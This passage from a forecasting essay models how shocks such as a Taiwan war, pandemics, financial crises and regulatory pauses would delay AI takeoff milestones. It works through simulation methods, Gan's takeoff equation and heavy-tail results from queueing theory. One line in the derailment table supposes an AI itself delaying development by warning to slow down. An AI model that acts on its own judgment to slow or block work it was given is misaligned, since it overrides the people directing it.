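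The comparison is limited because a country's consumption and an AI company's chip budget could respond differently to a crash. Investors might abandon AI entirely, or governments might protect it while the rest of the economy shrank. The historical record supports making severe shocks last for years, but it isn't enough to determine how many years a shock to AI would last.

### Rates and delays for the other shocks

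Where no forecast exists, the modeller can estimate a rate from past events. Two pandemics between 1900 and 2025, in 1918 and 2020, were severe enough to disrupt work and trade around the world. Two events in 126 years give a rate of 1.6% a year. This estimate is very uncertain because there are so few events. The usual 90% confidence interval for a count of two runs from 0.36 to 6.3 events, or from 0.3% to 5% a year. The count also depends on what qualifies as severe.

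The same method gives a rate of about 4% a year, with an interval of roughly 1% to 14%, for financial crises that cut investment in technology. This estimate counts two crises in the 46 years from 1980 to 2025, the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis. AI now depends on much larger investments than the technology companies of 2000 did, so past crises may be a poor guide to both the rate of future crises and the delay they would cause.

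A shortage of electricity or memory chips is harder to count because it usually develops gradually. A gradual shortage belongs in the baseline growth of compute. Only a sudden loss counts as a shock, such as one caused by a war in South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's advanced memory.

The table gives starting values for all these shocks. Where the evidence is listed as a guess, another modeller could reasonably choose very different numbers.

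| Shock | Yearly rate of reaching AI inputs | Delay | Input hit first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan invasion or blockade | 1–10%, middle 5% | Invasion: 1–9 years, middle 3. Blockade: 2 months to 2 years | New chips | Forecasts that disagree on the rate; weak estimates of the delay |
| Severe pandemic | 0.3–5%, middle 1.6% | 0–1 year | Staff and supply chains | Two past events for the rate; a guess for the delay |
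| Financial crisis | 1–14%, middle 4% | 6 months to 4 years | Money for chips and data centres | Two past events for the rate; a guess for the delay |
| Pause by one company | Too clustered to estimate | 0 to a few weeks; longer if the end depends on a safety condition | Training runs | Direct, but from one summer |
| Pause imposed or agreed by governments | 1–10% | 3 months to 10 years | Permission to train or do research | A guess; the upper limit is the delay proposed in *AI 2040: Plan A* |
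| Sudden limit on power or memory chips | 1–5% | 3 months to 2 years | Ability to build or run data centres | A guess |

Multiplying a shock's yearly rate by its mean delay shows which inputs need the most careful estimates. At the middle rate and with the delays for an invasion, the Taiwan risk adds an average of 0.049 × 4.3 ≈ 0.21 years, or two and a half months, for each year that AI is exposed to it. This is somewhat too high if many of the crises are blockades. The risk of a pandemic that causes a half-year delay adds about three days per year of exposure. Even a large error in the pandemic rate would hardly change the forecast, whereas the average delay from the Taiwan risk is almost ten times as long at the high rate as at the low rate.

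Some of these shocks are linked, since a war over Taiwan would probably also cause a financial crisis. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that TSMC's ten largest customers have a combined market value of $14 trillion and that the largest US technology companies make up more than 30% of the S&P 500. More than a fifth of the world's maritime trade also passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2022, so a war could delay other equipment for data centres. If a simulation draws wars and financial crises independently, it will produce too few futures in which AI companies lose their chips and their funding together. The modeller can fix this by giving each simulated war a high chance of starting a financial crisis. The separate rate for financial crises should then cover only those with other causes, and the simulation should count any time when a war and a financial crisis overlap only once.

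## Putting the delay into the simulation

The simplest way to use an estimated delay is to take a finished run and add the delay to every date after the shock. This works for run A above, where the halt froze the whole project. But most shocks leave some inputs growing, and then the delay depends on which inputs keep growing and when the shock comes.

### When months can be added to a finished run

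Adding twelve months to the later dates of a run assumes that only the date changes during those months. For this to hold, AI companies must resume research with the same chips, software, staff and money they had when it stopped, and all of these must start growing again at their old rates. Changes scheduled in the model must be delayed too, so a modeller who freezes a run of the AI Futures Model for three years should also move its built-in slowdown in compute growth three years later.

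Few real shocks meet this condition. If governments pause AI research, chip factories can keep running, so researchers return to larger data centres. A blockade of Taiwan would stop new chips but not research. In both cases, adding the full length of the shock to the run would overstate the delay.

A lasting slowdown delays later milestones more than earlier ones, so it doesn't correspond to any fixed number of months. If research runs at half speed from January 2028 onwards, a milestone due in January 2029 arrives one year late, while one due in January 2032 arrives four years late.

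In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and investment in compute also improves the algorithms. Since time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derived that time horizon must grow in proportion to compute. They then replaced the historical compute trend with OpenAI's compute projection. In the resulting forecast, AI that completes one-month tasks with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than under simple trend extrapolation. Their model rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, so it suits the years before the Automated Coder better than takeoff itself.

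### The procedure

To simulate a shock, the modeller pauses each run when the shock hits, changes the affected input, and uses the model's equations to calculate the resulting delay.

1. Draw the run's parameters as before, together with a shock rate λ, and then draw the time until the first shock. The computer picks a random number u between 0 and 1, and the wait is −ln(u)/λ years. At λ = 0.05, u = 0.95 gives a wait of about one year and u = 0.6 a wait of about ten. Draw the kind of shock and its length too, and repeat the process for later shocks.
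2. Run the model up to the shock and change only the inputs that the shock affects. A research pause sets the compute used for research to zero but lets the total stock of chips grow. An embargo stops the stock from growing but leaves research going.
3. Run on from the levels that capability, software and compute have reached. When the shock ends, let the affected input grow again, but don't restore what it lost unless there is a reason to expect a rebound. Continue until the run has passed both milestones or reached the last year of the simulation.
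4. Record the dates of the start and end milestones, and how long research stood still between them, so that both the takeoff duration and the active research time can be calculated.

The waiting-time formula in step 1 works only for a constant rate. If λ changes during the run, the simulation can instead start a shock each month with probability 1 − e^(−λ/12).

The modeller should pair each run with a second run that has the same parameters but no shocks. The difference between the two is the delay in that possible future. Comparing two separate batches of runs would mix the delay with random sampling differences, which can easily hide an effect of several months when the right tail is decades long. The modeller should also keep runs that don't reach a milestone before the simulation ends and count them as late, because discarding them would remove many of the runs that shocks delayed most.

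A simulation like this should produce the delays estimated earlier for each kind of shock, so the modeller shouldn't enter them as the lengths of the disruptions. For an invasion of Taiwan, the inputs are how long new chips stop arriving and how many existing ones the war destroys. The modeller can then check the result against the three-year median delay, at least for shocks that come well before takeoff.

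### Gan's takeoff model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has published a takeoff model small enough to work through by hand. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses it to study how regulators could limit the danger from AI by slowing its development, but the equation for AI progress can represent other shocks too. Takeoff in this model runs from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, so it leaves out the last step to ASI. Capability, written F, is 0 at the Automated Coder and 1 at TED-AI, and it grows at the rate

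dF/dt = φ(F) (xK)^ε.

Here K is the company's compute and x is the share it devotes to making AI more capable (50% at full speed). The exponent ε describes diminishing returns. Gan sets it to 1/2, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. The function φ(F) represents AI's help with its own development. In Gan's scenario, TED-AI does research ten times as fast as the Automated Coder with the same compute.

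The factor (xK)^ε is research capacity, or how fast compute lets research proceed at a fixed level of AI capability. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so in a year compute quadruples and research capacity doubles. In the equations, capacity grows at a rate γ = ln 2 / 12 ≈ 0.0578 a month, so e^(γt) equals 2^(t/12).

Takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. Research capacity grows 2.8-fold in that time, and AI's help multiplies the speed by another ten, so research is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. As a result, capability covers only 29% of the distance to TED-AI in the first year, and the second half of the distance takes about three months.

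### Deriving the delay from a pause

To find the delay, move everything that depends on capability to one side of the equation:

dF/φ(F) = (xK)^ε dt.

The left side adds up to the same total for a given milestone whenever the research happens, so each milestone requires a fixed amount of accumulated research capacity. One unit is a month of research with the compute available at the start of takeoff. An uninterrupted project accumulates (e^(γt) − 1)/γ units by month t. It reaches TED-AI in month 18, so TED-AI requires (2^1.5 − 1)/0.0578 ≈ 31.7 units.

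Now suppose that research stops for d months, starting in month z, while compute keeps growing. The project loses the capacity it would have used during the pause, which is (e^(γ(z+d)) − e^(γz))/γ units. A milestone that would have arrived in month t now arrives in a later month t′, when the project has made up the loss:

(e^(γt′) − 1)/γ − (e^(γ(z+d)) − e^(γz))/γ = (e^(γt) − 1)/γ.

Multiplying by γ and rearranging gives the pause rule, which applies to every milestone that the project had not reached when it stopped:

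e^(γt′) = e^(γt) + e^(γz)(e^(γd) − 1).

Once the length of takeoff is fixed, the delay at the end doesn't depend on the function φ. AI's help with research still affects how capability is spread over the 18 months.

For a twelve-month pause at the start, z = 0 and e^(γd) = 2. The right side is 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, so t′ = 12 log₂ 3.83 ≈ 23.2 months. The pause delays the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months, because the project resumes with four times the compute and twice the research capacity, so it needs 11.2 more months of research instead of 18.

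### Four shocks in the same model

If everything stops for twelve months, including compute growth, the project resumes where it left off. It still needs 18 months of research, so takeoff ends in month 30.0. The same accounting works for shocks that don't stop research.

If compute stops growing for twelve months while research continues, the project accumulates 12 units in that time, one a month. It needs another 19.7, which take 13.1 months to accumulate once growth resumes, so takeoff ends in month 25.1.

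Finally, suppose that half the compute disappears at the start and the rest immediately resumes its usual growth. At every later date, research capacity is √(1/2) ≈ 0.71 times what it would have been. The project therefore finishes when undamaged compute would have supplied 31.7/0.71 ≈ 44.8 units, which is in month 22.1.

The table also gives the results for the same shocks in month 12, when six months of full-speed research remain.

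| Shock | Takeoff ends if it strikes at the start | Delay | Takeoff ends if it strikes in month 12 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18.0 | – | Month 18.0 | – |
| Research stops for 12 months, compute keeps growing | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months | Month 27.3 | 9.3 months |
| Everything stops for 12 months | Month 30.0 | 12.0 months | Month 30.0 | 12.0 months |
| Compute stops growing for 12 months, research continues | Month 25.1 | 7.1 months | Month 19.2 | 1.2 months |
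| Half the compute disappears, then growth resumes | Month 22.1 | 4.1 months | Month 20.0 | 2.0 months |

Only the complete stop delays takeoff by its own length whenever it comes. A research pause causes a longer delay if it comes late in takeoff, because the project has less time left to benefit from the compute that arrived during the pause. A cut in chip supply causes a shorter delay if it comes late, because by month 12 the project already has most of the compute it will use. At the start of takeoff, a year without new chips causes a longer delay than a year without research, but in month 12 the pause causes almost eight times as much delay as the supply cut. A modeller who gave each kind of shock one fixed delay would miss this reversal.

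The compute results also support the earlier argument that a milestone is delayed by less than the chip supply is. Losing half the compute delays each later level of compute by six months, but it delays the end of takeoff by only 4.1 months.

This limits how much a war can prolong takeoff by cutting off new chips. Even if compute never grew again after the Automated Coder, the project would accumulate its 31.7 units in 31.7 months, a delay of 13.7 months, provided the existing chips kept working. Adding a three-year delay to a run already in takeoff just because new chips had stopped arriving would therefore be inconsistent with this model. For a delay that long, the war would also have to stop research or destroy most of the existing data centres.

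The delay can also differ between milestones in the same run. After a twelve-month pause at the start, the next small advance in capability comes almost twelve months late. The halfway point, due around month 15, comes about 6.0 months late, and TED-AI comes 5.2 months late. Gan measures a pause by its largest delay to any milestone, because a rival could overtake the paused company at any level of capability. A forecast of when takeoff ends depends instead on the delay to the last milestone.

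Research can also slow down without stopping. If its share of compute falls from x₀ to x for the whole of takeoff, research capacity falls by a factor M = (x₀/x)^ε, and

e^(γt′) − 1 = M(e^(γt) − 1).

One of Gan's examples is a rule that reserves most compute for customers and safety research, cutting the share for capability research from 50% to 7.7%. M is then about 2.5, and takeoff ends in month 30, the same month as it would after a complete one-year stop.

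The same equation can represent a pause before the Automated Coder, which means takeoff starts with more compute. It can also represent a government pooling several companies' compute, which raises K immediately.

### How much the delays depend on Gan's assumptions

Gan's parameters are assumptions, and the paper describes the magnitudes in its scenario as judgments, not estimates. In a companion paper on international agreements, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan lists ε and compute growth as assumed and fits the overall speed of research to the 18-month takeoff. The calculations above follow correctly from these numbers, but they aren't evidence that a real pause would cause a 5.2-month delay.

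A more general form of the pause rule shows which assumptions matter. If r months of full-speed research remain when the pause begins, the delay is

(1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(γd) − 1)e^(−γr)].

With r = 18 and d = 12, this gives 5.2 months again. If ε is 1, research capacity doubles every six months and the delay falls to 2.8 months. If ε is 1/4, capacity takes two years to double and the delay rises to 7.6 months. If compute doubled once a year instead of twice, the delay would also rise to 7.6 months.

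The delay also depends on how long takeoff lasts. Gan also tests a 36-month takeoff, for which the formula gives a delay of only 2.0 months from a year's pause at the start. Gan reports the AI Futures Model's median forecasts for this stretch as 9 to 18 months, which puts 18 months at the slow end, but the 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. A modeller should therefore draw new values for ε, the growth of compute and the length of takeoff in each run.

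Gan's assumption that compute would keep growing as usual during a pause is also questionable. Companies buy chips partly because they expect better AI to earn more money, and a pause of unknown length could make investors reluctant to pay for more. If compute stopped growing, the delay would be the full twelve months. The delay from a real pause might well be between 5.2 and 12 months, so the modeller should let the pause slow the growth of compute by an uncertain amount.

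How late milestones arrive also depends on what companies do with the extra compute. Under the pause rule, they return half of it to capability research. Gan points out that after a year's delay a company has four times the compute, so it could repeat its original path with an eighth of that compute and use the rest for safety research or customers. Every milestone would then come a full year late. A government that imposed a pause for safety reasons might require this, but companies racing each other would probably use as much compute as they could for capability research.

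For supply cuts, the main uncertainty is whether software can keep improving when compute stops growing. In Gan's model it can, so a year without compute growth causes a delay of 7.1 months at the start of takeoff. If the proportional relationship that Whitfill and colleagues derived held even over a single year, progress would stop when compute growth did, and the delay would be twelve months. They describe their experimental evidence as limited, and their result concerns a period in which AI contributed little to its own development. For shocks before the Automated Coder, it would still be sensible to use each assumption in some of the runs.

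### When interrupted work has to start over

In the simulation so far, research always resumes where it stopped. But sometimes an interruption also destroys earlier work. A company that discards a model after a safety incident has to train a new one, and a bombed chip factory has to be rebuilt.

Researchers who study computer failures have worked on this problem for decades. Gaver (1962), in *A waiting line with interrupted service, including priorities*, compared jobs that resume after an interruption with jobs that start again. Kulkarni, Nicola and Trivedi (1986), in *On Modeling the Performance and Reliability of Multi-Mode Computer Systems*, put both into one framework by keeping a running total of useful work, which grows at a speed that depends on the state of the machine. An interruption either leaves the total unchanged or resets it to zero, and the job ends when the total reaches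 the required amount. Gan's accumulated research capacity is also a running total, so a modeller can add restarts by resetting all or part of it.

Restarts make long jobs much longer. Suppose a job needs ℓ years without interruption and shocks arrive at a constant rate λ. An attempt succeeds with probability e^(−λℓ), and the average total time, not counting the halts themselves, is

(e^(λℓ) − 1)/λ.

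With one shock every twenty years on average, an 18-month job takes an average of 18.7 months. A ten-year job takes an average of 13 years. A forty-year job takes an average of 128 years, because gaps of forty years between shocks are rare.

This can produce a heavy tail, one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, even if the jobs themselves have no such tail. Let job lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so that the chance of a job longer than ℓ is e^(−ℓ/m). Such a job takes roughly x = e^(λℓ)/λ years with restarts. Solving for ℓ and substituting shows that, apart from a constant factor, the chance of a total time longer than x is

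(λx)^(−1/(λm)).

Long jobs are exponentially rare, but the time they take with restarts grows exponentially with their length, so the chance of taking longer than x falls roughly as a power of x when x is large. If m is ten years and λ is 0.05, the power is −2, so doubling x divides the chance by about four. Without restarts, going from 100 years to 200 would divide it by about 22,000. Restarts also double the mean, from ten years to twenty. If m is twenty years, the mean is infinite, and the average over simulated runs never settles, however many runs there are.

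*Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues, 2007) proves a much more general result. If job length has no upper limit, restarts always give the total time a heavy tail, whatever the distribution of the time between failures. If every job has the same length, the tail is exponential. The heavy tail therefore comes from restarts combined with uncertainty about how much work the job needs, and takeoff forecasts contain a great deal of that uncertainty.

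Completion times can have the same kind of power-law tail even when interruptions only slow the work. Baykal-Gürsoy, Figueroa-Candia and Duan (2025) found this in *Completion times of jobs on two-state service processes and their asymptotic behavior* for jobs that start over whenever the speed changes.

After a restart, a simulation must keep the parameters it drew at the beginning of the run, because if superintelligence is unusually hard to build in one possible future, it is still hard after a war. Asmussen and colleagues distinguish restarting the same job from replacing it with a new one of random length. Replacement removes the main source of the heavy tail, because a shorter job can take the place of an unusually long one. A modeller who drew new parameters after each shock would unknowingly be modelling replacement instead of a restart.

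A shock seems unlikely to force AI development as a whole to restart from scratch. Published methods, code and trained models exist in many copies, so even a major war would probably leave most of them intact. Restarts are more plausible for a single training run or factory, though companies can limit the loss from an interrupted run by saving its state regularly. A reasonable default is for the simulation to let research resume and reset only the training run or construction project that the shock destroyed.

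Growing compute also weakens the effect of restarts. The mathematical paper *Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems* (2015) considers restarted jobs whose speed changes with the date, as in Gan's model. Suppose a shock in month 12 destroys all progress since the Automated Coder, but research restarts at once. The project loses its first year of work, as it would with a pause at the start, so takeoff again ends in month 23.2. If the shock also stops research for a year while compute grows, takeoff ends in month 30.5, compared with 27.3 if the earlier progress had survived. The new attempt takes only 6.5 months because it begins with four times the original research capacity.

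As long as compute keeps growing at this rate, each new attempt needs a shorter gap between shocks, so the heavy tail can't develop. The tail can return in the late runs of a skewed forecast, where compute grows more slowly. The choice between resuming and restarting therefore affects the dates of those runs most.

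## How the distribution of arrival dates changes

Shocks are most likely to hit runs in which takeoff was already due late, so they change the early part of a forecast less than the late part. A short proof sets an upper limit on the change to the early part.

### A limit on how far early dates can slip

Let F(t) be the baseline chance that a milestone arrives within t years, and G(t) the same chance with shocks. Assume that shocks begin at a constant rate λ, that runs with early and late baseline dates face the same rate, and that shocks only delay milestones. (Some might bring them forward, which needs separate treatment.)

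Since no run arrives earlier than it would have without shocks, G(t) can't exceed F(t). A run due within t years also arrives on time if no shock begins before its due date, and the chance of that is at least e^(−λt). Therefore

e^(−λt) F(t) ≤ G(t) ≤ F(t).

The length of the delay doesn't appear in this formula, so even if every shock ended AI research forever, the chance of an early arrival could not fall below the left-hand side. With λ = 0.05 and time counted from August 2026, Lifland's 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 can fall no lower than 9.6%, and his 50% chance by January 2030 no lower than 42%. In November, he and his colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, which can fall only to 33–61%.

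For late dates this floor is too low to be useful. Lifland gives a 90% chance of arrival by October 2070, for which the formula gives a floor of 10%. That is lower than the floor for 2030, although the chance of having arrived can't fall over time. The formula treats every run as exposed to shocks until 2070, even though most runs arrive decades earlier. A better floor uses each run's own chance of avoiding shocks, which is e^(−λT) for a run due after T years. Even with only Lifland's three published percentiles, this raises the floor for 2070 to 0.1 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.11, or about 48%.

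If λ is uncertain, the modeller can draw a new rate for each run. The average rate still gives a valid floor if the draws are independent of the run's other parameters, because a mixture of high and low rates leaves more runs without a shock than applying the average rate to every run. If the rate changes over time, the total rate accumulated by year t replaces λt. For example, two years at 5% and a third at 15% add up to 0.25, so the floor is 78% of F(3).

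The result fails if fast progress makes shocks more likely. For example, if governments are more likely to go to war in runs where AI advances quickly, the runs where takeoff arrives early face a higher rate of shocks than average. The modeller then has to use that rate to calculate the floor.

### Ten runs with at most one shock

Ten equally likely runs illustrate what happens between the two limits. Without shocks, they reach the milestone after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 17 and 30 years. Shocks begin at a rate of 4% a year, and each run can have at most one, which delays the milestone by four years.

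| By the end of | Baseline chance of arrival | Chance with shocks | Floor, e^(−λt)F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 10% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Year 4 | 30% | 26.6% | 25.6% |
| Year 7 | 60% | 52.1% | 45.3% |
| Year 12 | 80% | 73.2% | 49.5% |
| Year 20 | 90% | 85.1% | 40.4% |

Six of the ten runs are due by year 7. The runs due in years 2 and 3 arrive by then even if a shock hits them, because a four-year delay moves them only to years 6 and 7. The runs due in years 4, 5, 6 and 7 arrive by then only if they avoid a shock, with chances of 85%, 82%, 79% and 76% respectively. An average of 3.21 of these four runs arrive by year 7, which brings the total to 5.21 of the ten runs, or 52.1%.

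The chance lost by any date therefore comes entirely from runs due in the four years before it. For a fixed delay of d years and at most one shock,

F(t) − G(t) = the sum, over runs due between t − d and t, of each run's probability × (1 − e^(−λT)).

The loss in the chance of arrival is largest in year 7, at 7.9 percentage points, because four of the ten runs are due in the preceding four years. The loss falls to zero by year 16 because no run is due between years 12 and 16, and every earlier run has arrived by then even if a shock delayed it. It returns in year 17, when another run is due. Shocks therefore reduce the chance of arrival most just after many runs are due, whether that is early or late in the forecast.

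The average delay grows steadily with a run's baseline arrival date. It is 0.3 years for the run due in year 2, which has a 7.7% chance of a four-year delay, and 2.8 years for the run due in year 30. The average across all ten runs is 1.14 years, which raises the mean arrival time from 9.5 to 10.6 years.

Engineers also simplify by assuming at most one interruption. *Heuristic Approximations for Closed Networks* (2016) models a shovel that loads trucks in an open-pit mine. The loading time is the normal time, plus one repair time if the shovel breaks down before loading ends. Breakdowns come every 300 minutes on average, so a second one during the same loading would be rare. In the ten-run example, the chance of two or more shocks is under 2% for the run due in year 5 but 34% for the run due in year 30. A forecast with a long right tail therefore needs to allow for repeated shocks.

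### The mean and variance with repeated shocks

Suppose now that shocks can recur, that research resumes where it stopped, and that no new shock begins during a halt. A run that needs T years of research then arrives after

A = T + D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N

years, where N is the number of shocks and the Ds are their delays. The delays are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ. In T years of research the average number of shocks is λT, so the average total delay is λμT. Averaging over all runs, and writing E for an average, gives

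E[A] = (1 + λμ) E[T].

The variance has two sources. Runs differ in the research they need, and the factor 1 + λμ stretches those differences. Runs that need the same research also differ in luck. The number of shocks follows a Poisson distribution, for which the variance of the total delay is λT E[D²]. Adding the two sources gives

Var(A) = (1 + λμ)² Var(T) + λ E[D²] E[T].

For the ten runs, with λ = 0.04 and every delay equal to four years, 1 + λμ is 1.16. The mean rises from 9.5 to 11.0 years, an average delay of 1.52 years, compared with 1.14 years without repeated shocks. The standard deviation rises from 8.1 to 9.7 years. Most of that increase comes from the stretching. Luck contributes only 6 of the total variance of 94 because the runs already differed so much.

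The same factor occurs in queueing theory. *Tail Probabilities in Queueing Processes* (2012) considers a machine that serves customers and sometimes breaks down. The breakdowns multiply the load on the machine by 1 plus the failure rate times the average repair time. In the AI case, if a second war can begin during the first and adds its full length to the delay, the factor becomes 1/(1 − λμ), or 1.19 instead of 1.16. If the two wars overlap, the factor is less than 1.19.

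These formulas also assume a constant rate of shocks. When the rate changes, a delay can move the rest of the research into a safer or a more dangerous period. *Sequencing, task failures, and capacity* (2025) points out that when jobs start over after a breakdown, a changing rate also means that the attempts no longer share one distribution. If a modeller thinks the risk of war will triple in 2030, a one-year pause in 2029 adds a year and also exposes another year of research to the higher risk. The simulation handles this automatically if it draws shocks month by month.

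### Frequent short shocks and rare long ones

The mean depends only on the product λμ, so very different shocks can cause the same average delay. For example, λμ is 0.16 both for halts of about two weeks (0.04 years) that begin four times per year of research and for four-year halts that begin once per 25 years of research.

| Run due in | Average delay in both cases | Frequent short halts: typical arrival | Rare long halts: chance of no delay | Rare long halts: average delay if any |
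|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 0.3 years | Year 2.3 | 92% | 4.2 years |
| Year 6 | 1.0 years | Year 7.0 | 79% | 4.5 years |
| Year 17 | 2.7 years | Year 19.7 | 51% | 5.5 years |
| Year 30 | 4.8 years | Year 34.8 | 30% | 6.9 years |

When halts are short and frequent, each run has many of them, so the total delay is fairly predictable. Even the run due in year 30 arrives around year 34.8 with a standard deviation of only about five months. All arrival times are multiplied by roughly 1.16, so G(t) is close to F(t/1.16). Lifland's August median for the Automated Coder would move from January 2030 to summer 2030, and his 90th percentile from 2070 to late 2077.

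At four shocks a year, early dates move little only because the early runs end before many two-week halts can occur. The floor on early dates is almost zero and doesn't limit the shift, because the chance of getting through two years without a shock is 0.03%.

Rare long halts don't affect most early runs but delay a few of them by years. At this rate, Lifland's 50% chance of arrival by January 2030 would stay above 43%, but the runs hit by a halt would typically arrive around four years late. If halts are rarer and longer, they delay fewer early runs, but for longer. If a 40-year halt begins once in 250 years, λμ is still 0.16, and the run due in year 2 has a 99% chance of arriving on time. But the standard deviation of the ten-run forecast rises to 12.2 years, compared with 9.7 for four-year halts and 9.4 for two-week ones.

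Modeling wars as a small reduction in research speed, as suggested earlier for company pauses, would therefore give misleading results. Spreading the average delay from a war evenly over all runs makes the early arrival dates too late. It also removes the futures in which AI is delayed by many years, which are the main reason to include wars.

### When shocks create a heavy tail

Rare long shocks put more probability in the right tail, but they don't necessarily make it heavy, which would require it to shrink more slowly than any exponential curve. If the baseline tail shrinks exponentially and delays have a fixed length, the tail with shocks is somewhat longer but still exponential.

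Suppose the baseline chance of needing more than t years is e^(−t/10), and four-year delays begin at λ = 0.04. For a run that needs T years of research, the average of e^(sA) is

exp{T [s + λ(e^(4s) − 1)]}.

The average of this over all runs is finite only while the expression in square brackets is below 1/10. The expression reaches 1/10 at s = 0.084, which is the rate at which the new tail shrinks, so the chance of arriving after year x falls roughly as e^(−x/11.9). The time scale of the tail has lengthened from 10 years to 11.9. This is slightly more than the 11.6 years that the factor 1.16 would give, because the latest runs often had unusually many shocks.

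If research resumes where it stopped after each delay, delays can give the arrival date a heavy tail only when their lengths are heavy-tailed. Insurers face a similar problem when they add up a random number of claims of random size. *Tails of random sums of a heavy-tailed number of light-tailed terms*, by Robert and Segers, starts from a standard result. If claim sizes have a sufficiently heavy tail and the number of claims doesn't, the chance that the total exceeds a large x is about the average number of claims multiplied by the chance that a single claim exceeds x. An enormous total almost always comes from one enormous claim. In a takeoff forecast, an enormous total delay would likewise come from one very long war or ban rather than many ordinary crises.

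A heavy tail of delays can have little effect on forecasts for this century. In the exponential baseline with a mean of ten years, 0.67% of runs take more than 50 years without any shocks. Suppose the chance that a delay exceeds x years is 1/x² for any x above one. A run has 0.4 shocks on average, so the chance that shocks add more than 50 years is about 0.4/2,500, or 0.016%. The heavy tail overtakes the baseline only at around 100 years. At 200 years, the chance is about one in 100,000 for the shocks and two in a billion for the baseline. A modeller interested in this century would learn more from estimating how often ten-year delays happen than from determining the mathematical class of the tail.

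A permanent ban is a more extreme case. Some runs then never arrive, and the cumulative probability levels off below 100%.

### When shocks only stretch a heavy tail

A baseline can also have a heavy tail of its own. Li and colleagues show how one can arise from uncertainty about whether AI progress will feed on itself strongly enough to keep accelerating. In their model the strength of this feedback is a growth exponent ε. Progress accelerates without limit if ε is positive, however small it is, but a small ε makes the process very slow. In the version without randomness, the wait until capability becomes infinite is

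T = 1/(εg),

where g is the current growth rate of capability, about 15% a month in their illustration. The wait exceeds t only if ε lies between 0 and 1/(gt). For large t this is a narrow interval next to zero, and the probability in it is roughly its width multiplied by the probability density at zero. The chance of waiting longer than t is therefore proportional to 1/t.

This tail is heavy enough to make the average wait infinite, even among runs in which acceleration is certain to happen eventually. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a published 90% range of 0.727 to 2.094 for the returns to research, a ratio that must exceed 1 for ε to be positive. Under their chosen distribution, the probability that it exceeds 1 is 74%. In those cases the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15.0% of waits exceed five years and 7.4% exceed ten. For large t, the probability of waiting longer than t approaches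 8.67 months divided by t. If every parameter were known, the random timing of discoveries would produce only an exponential tail, so the heavy tail comes from uncertainty about ε. Li and colleagues don't defend the range or the distribution as a forecast, and a real project might not keep the same ε for decades.

What shocks do to such a tail follows from the main result of Robert and Segers, which covers the opposite case from enormous claims: a number of claims with a heavier tail than their sizes. To apply it, divide a run into years of research. Each research year takes one calendar year plus any delay that begins in it, or 1 + λμ years on average. The total time is then a sum with one term per research year, and for large x

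P(A > x) ≈ P(T > x/(1 + λμ)).

Shocks average out over a run that needs centuries of research, so all such runs stretch by nearly the same factor. The theorem holds even when the average of T is infinite, as with a 1/t tail. It requires that shocks be independent of how much research a run needs, and that the average of D^r be finite for some r above 1, which is slightly stronger than requiring the delays to have a finite mean.

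With λμ = 0.16, the constant in the 1/t tail rises from 8.67 months to about 10.1. The chance of waiting more than ten years rises from 7.4% to about 8.6% if the shocks are short and frequent. Four-year halts with the same λμ raise it to nearly 9%, because ten years isn't long enough for them to average out. In both cases, uncertainty about the feedback accounts for far more of the late runs than the shocks do. The mean and variance are infinite with or without shocks, so the modeller should report percentiles instead.

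If the baseline and the delays both have power-law tails with finite means, the tail that shrinks more slowly determines how quickly the chance of a very late arrival falls. For example, if the chance of a delay longer than x falls as 1/x², the delays would set the tail when the baseline's falls as 1/x³, but would only stretch a baseline whose tail falls as 1/x^1.5, leaving that rate unchanged.

For jobs that must start over after each failure, Asmussen and colleagues prove that when job lengths have a power-law tail and failures arrive at a constant rate, the chance that the total time exceeds x falls only as a power of 1/log x. If job lengths without failures have a 1/t tail, this chance is roughly proportional to 1/log x, so squaring x, say from 1,000 years to a million, only halves it. A model that combined uncertain feedback with complete restarts would produce many runs that effectively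 never finish. Those runs would result from two idealisations, since AI research as a whole is unlikely to restart from nothing and growing compute shortens each new attempt.

### Deadlines and derailment factors

Some forecasts ask only whether AI will arrive by a given year. It is then tempting to treat shocks as a single factor and multiply the baseline chance by the chance of avoiding "derailment". The most detailed attempt comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, an essay for a forecasting contest. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in wide use. They multiply ten conditional probabilities to get a 0.4% chance of it by 2043. Five concern technology and production and have a product of about 1%. The other five are the chances of avoiding derailment:

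| Source of derailment | Chance of avoiding it by 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| Delay caused by AI itself, such as an AI's warning to slow down | 90% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Severe economic depression | 95% | 98% |
| All five together | 38% | 72% |

Each factor depends on the chance of a shock and the chance that the shock delays transformative AGI past 2042. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, mostly because of Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a war would cause this delay, which gives a 30% chance of derailment by war. For depressions, they estimate 10% and 50%, which gives 5%.

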